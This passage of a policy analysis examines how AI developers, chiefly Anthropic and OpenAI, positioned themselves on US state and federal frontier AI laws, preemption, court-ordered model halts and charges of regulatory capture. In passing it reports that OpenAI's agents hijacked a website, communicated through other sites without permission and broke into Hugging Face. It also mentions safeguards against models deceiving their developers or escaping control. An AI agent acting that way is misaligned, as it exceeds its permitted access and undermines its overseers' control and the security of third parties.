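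Anthropic's donation is better evidence of sincere support than its statements, because it cost $20 million, more than six times what the company spent on federal lobbying in 2025. It was still less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Donating to elect candidates who want AI safeguards is also an imprecise way to hurt a particular competitor, since a resulting law might hurt Anthropic as easily as xAI.

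### Whether existing compliance systems explain the positions

Companies that had already built compliance systems were generally more supportive of regulation, with Anthropic among the most supportive and Meta among the least. But Google had tested its models and published a safety framework since 2024, and it still opposed bills directly or through trade groups. Musk endorsed SB 1047 even though xAI had few such systems at the time.

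OpenAI's change between 2025 and 2026 is more revealing. It had opposed SB 1047 even though it had already published system cards and a safety framework. In August 2025, it tried to avoid separate duties under SB 53. By the time Illinois lawmakers debated SB 315, SB 53 had been in force for several months, so OpenAI already had to do most of the work the bill would require. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the laws of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring.

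SB 53 may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to accept the next law, a modest case of policy feedback. A wish for uniform rules explains this change at least as well as a wish to burden competitors does. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) used the term "reverse federalism" for states settling on similar rules that Congress can later adopt. A company that wants this outcome would probably support copies of existing laws and resist unusual ones, however much either burdened its competitors.

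### Duties that bind the leaders

Until 2026, the leading companies usually did not support duties that would restrict their own decisions. OpenAI opposed the release ban in SB 1047, and Anthropic objected to penalties imposed before harm had occurred. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after lawmakers removed the audit requirement, although there is no evidence that it asked them to.

The audit in Illinois was the first clear exception, and Amodei's second essay goes much further. Blocking the training of a frontier model would hurt a leading company more than almost anyone else, because only a few companies can train one. The waiting period would also hurt the leaders most, because it would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones. A smaller company could keep using its weaker models for research during the wait and catch up.

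But the fifth principle could have the opposite effect. If the standards made it slower and more expensive to reach today's level of capability, the companies already there would have more time before competitors caught up. Glantz and colleagues made a similar point about tobacco, that a law that slows change in a market helps its leader. Amodei's outline leaves the thresholds to later legislation, so it isn't yet clear whether the principle would mainly slow Anthropic or its rivals.

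OpenAI and Anthropic supported laws with a $500 million revenue test, although the theory in its simplest form predicts that companies wanting to raise their rivals' costs would resist exemptions for small competitors. Lehane wrote that federal rules should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and should spare start-ups and most open models. The competitors such rules could still burden are Google, Meta, xAI and any well-funded newcomer. OpenAI wants the duties to depend on a model's capabilities, which could cover a new laboratory with billions of dollars but little revenue. That would benefit a company worried about new rivals, but it would also close an obvious gap in the state laws.

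### Why the positions changed in 2026

Incidents are the most obvious explanation for the companies' statements in September. The Business Times noted that OpenAI's statement came after reports that its agents had hijacked a German website and communicated through other sites without permission. Amodei himself cited the Hugging Face attack. Incidents explain less about why, in the spring and early summer, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit and OpenAI asked for federal testing.

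Government intervention came too late to explain those positions, but it may have influenced the July proposals. Within five weeks of those proposals, the Trump administration twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that might have a release blocked or delayed by an improvised order has good reason to prefer a formal procedure with known rules. Amodei insisted on a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, which fits this concern.

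Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argued that Amodei's first essay appeared when the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had made fears about AI mainstream. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were too far ahead of other companies to lose much by slowing down. A large lead makes a slowdown less risky commercially, but Anthropic's own policy also requires such a lead before the company will delay a dangerous model alone. The lead is therefore consistent with both commercial caution and the company's stated safety policy.

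Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for responsibility could reassure investors. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of Amodei's second essay, so investors didn't seem worried by the promise of slower development. Amodei gave another commercial reason to act responsibly. He wrote that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice. A reputation for safety can help a company hire even if no competitor's costs rise.

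OpenAI and Anthropic took their positions that summer, before the Democrats won the November midterms, so the result itself can't explain them, though both companies may have expected it. OpenAI wanted a law before December, which is consistent with expecting a Democratic win. It may have hoped, as Philip Morris did, that a Republican Congress would pass a milder law. But a company alarmed by its own agents would also want Congress to act quickly.

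Amodei published his detailed proposals after the election, when Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. If he had only wanted a mild law, he could have offered much less than a government power to stop training. He may have wanted to influence a bill that Democrats would write anyway. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any attempt to regulate AI. If he is right, a company risks less by asking for a strict law in 2027 than it would under a president willing to sign one.

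## What developers did when existing AI laws were threatened

Since May 2025, the developers have had several chances to defend state AI laws. Congress tried to suspend those laws, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them, and two federal bills would have overridden parts of them. Anthropic publicly fought the first attempt and wrote one of the two bills, while xAI sued three states.

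### The attempted moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal broadband money. Neither version replaced the state rules with federal safety rules. The freeze would have blocked the frontier safety laws of California and New York, but neither state had enacted its law yet, so developers had no such law to defend.

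Lawfare said technology companies and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were working for the freeze largely behind closed doors. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had made a milder request that March, asking the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

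Anthropic opposed the freeze. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei called it "too blunt" in a newspaper article. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI would change too much in ten years and that regulators could end up with no oversight at all. He wanted Congress to require developers to publish how they test their models, and he accepted that this federal standard could then replace state laws. He was defending the states' power to act until Congress did, not a permanent right to keep stricter rules.

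The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei's article was a small part of the opposition, which included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Supporters of the freeze tried again and failed that autumn, during negotiations over the annual defense bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, warned that blocking state laws could entrench the industry's power, and urged Congress to set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

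### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off some federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported.

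An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needed a court to strike the law down, an agency with the power to override it, or a new statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no such authority. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

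Political pressure from the administration worked faster than going to court, and it stopped a frontier safety bill in Utah, a Republican state. HB 286 would have imposed duties similar to California's, at the same compute and revenue thresholds. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

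### xAI's lawsuits

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and health care. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, making its first constitutional challenge in an AI case. It argued that the law itself discriminated because it exempted efforts to increase diversity.

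According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech by making it change what its chatbot, Grok, said and by requiring disclosures. Its other main argument was that Colorado was regulating conduct far outside its borders, since the law applied to any system that affected even one resident.

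Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only reason for the change. Governor Jared Polis had signed the original reluctantly in 2024 and was already worried that it would drive technology companies away.

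xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend that law while the case continued. In August 2026 the Justice Department also backed xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on "nudify" software, which makes fake nude images of real people, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

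None of these laws concerns catastrophic risk. But SB 53 also makes companies publish information and affects models sold outside California. If xAI won its arguments about required disclosures or regulation across state borders, it or another company could try them against the frontier safety laws.

Accounts of the Colorado case don't mention any developer filing in the law's defense. A developer could have filed a brief, as the drug companies did for the FDA, without paying for a lawsuit. The comparison is a little unfair because a discrimination law has less to do with the safety work that Anthropic or OpenAI had already paid for. But the order threatened state AI laws generally, so a company worried about SB 53 had a reason to help defeat the argument against Colorado's law early.

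### A complaint under SB 53

A safety law can also become ineffective if companies can ignore it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or working against its developer, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

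OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed this model couldn't. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute was entirely about how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, which suggests that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less or writing more carefully.

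Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 also reduces that risk. thezvi objected that the company had prepared one document for the law and another "for real", but did not allege that Anthropic had broken the law. A law that companies can satisfy this way costs them little, so they have little reason to attack or defend it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious threat to the state laws came from legislators who wanted to regulate AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft combined federal safety duties with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

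Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposal the best federal framework yet for frontier AI, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to fight state protections in court. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286, said three years was "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

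On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, it uses the same compute threshold as the state laws and places its heaviest duties on a top tier of "very large" developers. Those companies would need continuing assessments by licensed independent verification organizations.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have a harder job than auditors in Illinois, who check only whether a company followed its own framework. The verifiers would also judge whether the framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. King, a supporter at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised this approach because it avoids fixing technical standards in the law. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, pointed out that the government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work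 proved unreliable.

The secretary of commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) said the developer could then demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. A company that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

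In exchange, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. Whether SB 53 and its counterparts would survive depends on how "new" is interpreted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would not override laws such as Illinois's, but Hashim (2026) read the FRONTIER Act as overriding all three state laws in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

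Other proposals offered preemption as an incentive. The office of Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, described a bill that would give models protection from some state liability if they met the best safety practices defined by a federal body. Liccardo promoted this as "a decisive regulatory advantage over less safe competitors". He was openly appealing to the motive Salop and Scheffman had described, though any developer whose model qualified would get the reward.

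Free-market groups wanted preemption for its own sake or to reduce costs. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced state rules with a single one. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would come from taxes on the growth it expected from faster AI adoption.

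### What Anthropic's draft would have done

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Like the state laws, the draft would require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The table compares its other main provisions with the alternatives.

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
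|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit in Illinois only | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Registered evaluators, no license |
| Power to stop a model | Ordinary court orders only | Commerce orders first, developer challenges afterwards | Commerce must persuade a federal judge first |
| Federal power to update standards | None | Broad | Almost none |
| Effect on state frontier rules | – | Bars new duties in three areas | Overrides rules in the same areas and bars states from suspending models |

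The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule about fees. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

The rule's weakness was that it did not require evaluators to be licensed. Because they could certify themselves, Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, Hashim reported. Cheap, undemanding audits would also remove most of the rule's commercial advantage for a leading company, because they would burden neither the leader nor its competitors.

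Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Business Today, the danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took the numbers from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must assess and write about, not to decide when the government can intervene. The draft also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 covers.

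thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face without killing anyone or causing $1 billion in damage. Such an incident would not have met the threshold, even if it showed that the company had lost control of its agents. The government could have acted only if it could show that something far worse was about to happen.

Even then, the Commerce Department couldn't have halted the model on its own. It would have had to petition the federal district court in Washington and make its own detailed case. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. No other federal agency could have halted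 a model.

The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It went further than the FRONTIER Act, with a provision meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this could make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than under existing law. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

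### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates had expected more from Anthropic. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". thezvi accused the company of using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override the important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, asked how anyone could look at the summer's incidents and think a plan from June was still enough.

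In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic had said that Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. Bores used this statement against the company. He argued that the October draft was weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than the existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't have preempted them.

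Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Bullock liked its rules on evaluators' access to information and initially called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", more than any other leading developer had offered. His main complaint was that a bill introduced in October should have been stronger than one from July, because politicians had become much more worried about AI in between.

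Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered publicly a few days later. He said the draft turned the June framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He defended preemption on practical grounds, arguing that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a safety law that didn't also limit regulation somewhere, and that common federal standards made sense for test disclosures and incident reports.

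He compared the court procedure for blocking models to the emergency powers that governments already use for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and the law had to guard against its abuse, but the standard of proof couldn't be so high that nobody ever used it. thezvi replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary harm, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards.

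Cimino called the wording of the section on preemption "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The new version would make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also promised policy proposals on requirements for evaluators and said the company was studying ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He did not firmly promise to lower the threshold or the burden of proof, but he invited further discussion of both.

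### Did Anthropic fear the government?

Hashim thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic had good reason to worry. In early 2026 the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. In June the administration halted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models without any established procedure. thezvi, who favors a strong power to stop models, described the June action as improvised and said it had damaged American allies' trust. A watchdog group later sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

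The change in Anthropic's position fits this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Four months later, his company's draft gave that decision to a judge. Bullock noted that the powers to order emergency shutdowns and write new rules, which the draft weakened most, were the easiest for a hostile president to abuse. Someone who took safety seriously might weaken them for that reason.

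Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom on 15 October, the day before the leak, also supports the idea that the company wanted a judge involved. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted California's attorney general to be able to ask a court to pause the release, internal use or further development of a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wrote to Newsom five days later supporting shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but it didn't endorse court orders.

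But the letter is hard to reconcile with the rest of the federal draft. Anthropic was asking California for a power that the draft would apparently have taken away from every state. It also told Newsom that developers should pay auditors through a state-run fund, while the draft let them pay their evaluators directly. Perhaps different teams wrote the two documents, or Anthropic expected much less from Congress than from California. Either way, the company asked for stronger rules in California, where a strong law was more likely to pass, while accepting weaker ones in a federal bill that would have overridden that law.

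Fear of the Trump administration explains why the draft required a court order and barred other federal agencies from halting a model. It may also explain why the draft didn't let officials license evaluators, since a hostile government could refuse to approve the ones a company trusted. It doesn't explain why state courts should lose the power to suspend a model, or why the judge should hear about the harm from a halt but not the harm from doing nothing. Those provisions would have protected Anthropic from any government, including one that acted fairly and had good evidence. They would have protected its competitors equally, so the draft looks more like an attempt to limit the whole industry's legal risk than to raise rivals' costs.

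### From a ceiling to a floor

The federal bills began to change after the Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people better than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, and it was unclear who would decide which law was more protective.

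Amodei took a similar position on 30 November, writing that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor rather than a ceiling and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". This went beyond Cimino's promised corrections and reversed the most damaging part of the October draft. The position was also easier to take by then, because the leading House bill had already moved the same way and Democrats had little reason to override state laws they supported.

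Amodei also left out the October draft's arrangement for blocking models. He promised to make legislation based on his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock, who had been fairly generous in October, no longer believed him. In a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*, he suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei described and see whether Anthropic would support it.

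### What the developers defended

| Threat to state laws | Developers in favor | Developers against | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Google, Meta and Microsoft, through lobbyists | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| 2025 executive order | No clear public campaign | No known court filing | Task force active; state frontier laws still stand |
| Suits against Colorado and Minnesota | xAI | No known court filing | Colorado replaced its law |
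| FRONTIER Act's original preemption | Trade groups wanted one national rule | Anthropic's June policy set conditions | Sponsor proposed a floor instead |
| Anthropic's October draft | Anthropic | – | Anthropic promised a revision |

Few of the companies regulated by these laws defended them. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is the clearest example of a company doing so, but no frontier safety law existed at the time, so Anthropic can't have been protecting money it had already spent on complying with one. Once SB 53 was in force, Anthropic offered Congress a bill that would have replaced most of it. OpenAI had supported several state laws but wanted them to become a national standard.

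The developers therefore mostly defended a uniform national version of the rules they already followed. A national law would let them keep their testing teams and most of their documents while dealing with one regulator, and none of them had an investment like Honeywell's that depended on a particular state law. The October draft would also have limited how strict the rules could become, by stopping states from writing stricter rules on the same subjects and giving federal officials almost no power to write them. Anthropic abandoned that position under pressure from safety advocates and some of the people who had written the state laws. The developers' compliance spending played no visible part in protecting the state laws.

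## The charge of regulatory capture and the replies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025). Many safety advocates complain of nearly the opposite, that the leading developers use their influence to keep rules weak. Other critics say the developers will come to control the evaluators who are supposed to check them.

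Each charge needs its own evidence. An exemption for start-ups, for example, answers much of Sacks's criticism but not the criticism that the law is too weak.

### "A DMV for AI"

In May 2025 Sacks called mass job losses and a loss of human control "legitimate things to worry about" but said that Anthropic exaggerated them to serve an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account of his campaign, also quotes his attack in August 2026 on plans for a standards body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses, and expected models to wait in line for tests while China moved ahead.

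The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar argument in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He applied Yandle's theory to AI and described the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source models.

The commentator Erick Erickson repeated the charge in a September 2026 column for Townhall. He pointed to the fixed cost of audits and compared AI regulation to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column and concluded that the campaign looked like capture. Claude's conclusion adds little weight to the charge, because chatbots often endorse an accusation when asked to gather material for it.

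The airline comparison fits a licensing system much better than it fits the state AI laws, because the board could refuse to let a new airline fly, but no state office can refuse to let a company train or sell a model. Erickson also wrote that if Congress tied federal approval to model size, Anthropic would meet the threshold and start-ups would not. Under the existing state laws, by contrast, companies below the threshold are exempt.

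In his reply to Sacks, Amodei said Anthropic hadn't supported SB 53 until it exempted all but the biggest developers, according to 404 Media. Smaller frontier developers still have a few basic duties, but not the expensive ones. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more relevant to Amodei's later proposals, which would let the government block a model. Even under those, Anthropic and OpenAI would often have to wait in the queue for review, because they release so many models.

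Sacks has a stronger case on open models. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he warned against labeling Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. He said two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A small company that can download a capable model and train it further avoids most of the cost of building one. A policy that discouraged this would hurt the rivals a leading developer might fear, and a revenue exemption wouldn't help them. But this dispute is about trade and intellectual property, and someone could agree with Sacks on it and still support safety tests for the largest developers.

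The critics have commercial interests too. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. Andreessen's firm has invested in Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, well-funded new laboratories that a broader law might cover. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seemed to benefit the accuser, and cited Andreessen and his firm as examples. These interests are a good reason to check the critics' facts, but commercial interests don't make either the critics or Anthropic wrong.

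### Rules the companies helped to write

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic asks only for rules that give it an advantage, such as making every company adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already uses. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

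Other critics point to the gap between Anthropic's warnings and the policies it asks for. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted that Amodei warned of a possible civilizational catastrophe but proposed starting with transparency legislation to address the danger of losing control of AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the argument of a critic who accused Anthropic of systematically trying to weaken or kill strong safety rules in the EU, California and New York.

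The public record supports part of that accusation, since Anthropic did get SB 1047 weakened. But Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom in the bill's favor, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to kill it. Anthropic also signed the EU's code of practice in full.

The companies usually reply that a modest law may be all that can pass. The veto of SB 1047 and the failure of Utah's milder bill support that view. But Illinois's audit requirement passed almost unanimously with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support, so what can pass depends partly on what the leading companies will accept. If a company opposes an audit requirement and then says that one is politically impossible, its own opposition may be part of the reason.

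The companies' other defense is that legislators need their knowledge. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry involvement is inevitable and useful, because it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing. But a former congressional staffer told them that companies prefer to argue over technical details. The staffer compared debating companies on those details to disputing the military's strategy using its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily.

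Sacks and Karpf could both be right about the same rule. The same former staffer thought some large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would require nothing new of them but would burden their competitors.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues ran 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former; five were with academics and researchers; six were with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation; and four were with people from European and British organizations. They did not contact anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

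Most interviewees didn't think the industry had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, while only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry weren't yet a goal, because developers hadn't found a way to make money from their products. Another said regulatory barriers didn't matter when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

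The table gives the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or publishing favorable ones | 9 |
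| Status | Relying on executives' prestige and technical reputation | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

AI companies can set the agenda for legislation by publishing their own safety frameworks. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that legislators come to treat these policies as the natural form for a law. SB 53 later required companies to write and follow such frameworks. But Wei and colleagues added that self-regulation can be beneficial, so the law's resemblance to company policies doesn't by itself prove capture.

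The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably encouraged people to mention the items on it. The counts don't measure how strongly a channel affected any decision. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited interviewees partly through personal referrals.

The interviews are also dated. When they took place, no general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, and no interviewee thought companies were trying to capture the institutions that would enforce such rules. The argument that AI companies have no business worth protecting no longer holds either. Karpf noted that Anthropic had reached two consecutive profitable quarters by September 2026.

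The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more pessimistic, arguing in "AI safety and regulatory capture" (AI & Society, 2025) that efforts to regulate AI safety carry a serious risk of capture. R Street cites research that gives two reasons for this risk: public panic about the technology and the companies' superior knowledge of it. Both make capture easier, but neither shows how often it happens or whether the resulting rule would be too strict or too weak. Public panic could also push legislators to adopt rules that the companies oppose.

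### Who pays the evaluators

Amodei said organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, could place evaluators inside developers. Sacks answered that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Bass (2026), a Substack author, called for a congressional investigation and wrote that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll".

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for access to their models. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator who accepts them isn't independent. The tokens don't pay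 anyone's salary, but METR would struggle to do its work if developers stopped providing them.

Bass's claim about the payroll depends on an indirect connection. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, gave his Anthropic shares to charity. Bass valued them at more than $7.7 billion and said they made up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. He called the foundation the dominant funder of METR and similar groups, and argued that they therefore had too much to lose if Anthropic failed.

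Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the claim but reported some of the facts behind it. Forbes had estimated that the shares were at most 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, they would be worth at most about $7.7 billion, so Bass treated the maximum as the minimum. Moskovitz confirmed that "our foundation" held the shares and said he got no personal benefit. Good Ventures' latest tax filing reported $10.1 billion in assets but did not name Anthropic.

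METR's list of major supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, which directs much of Moskovitz's giving. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Funders* lists several grants from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. SE Gyges found an indirect link to METR, a $10 million grant from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspected that the money had been intended for METR from the start but said he couldn't prove it. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably doesn't depend on that grant.

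METR's own list includes another possible link. In it, METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending donations, and Erickson pointed out that this fund directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. In a comment on *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, someone who appears to be Tallinn defended investing in AI and spending the profits on AI safety. The commenter argued that well-known founders would have raised the money anyway.

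The evidence contradicts the claim that Anthropic pays METR, but some of METR's money may come from people who gain financially when Anthropic does. These donors might prefer good news about Anthropic, but they might also want accurate warnings, since they fund safety research to prevent a disaster.

### Personal ties and access

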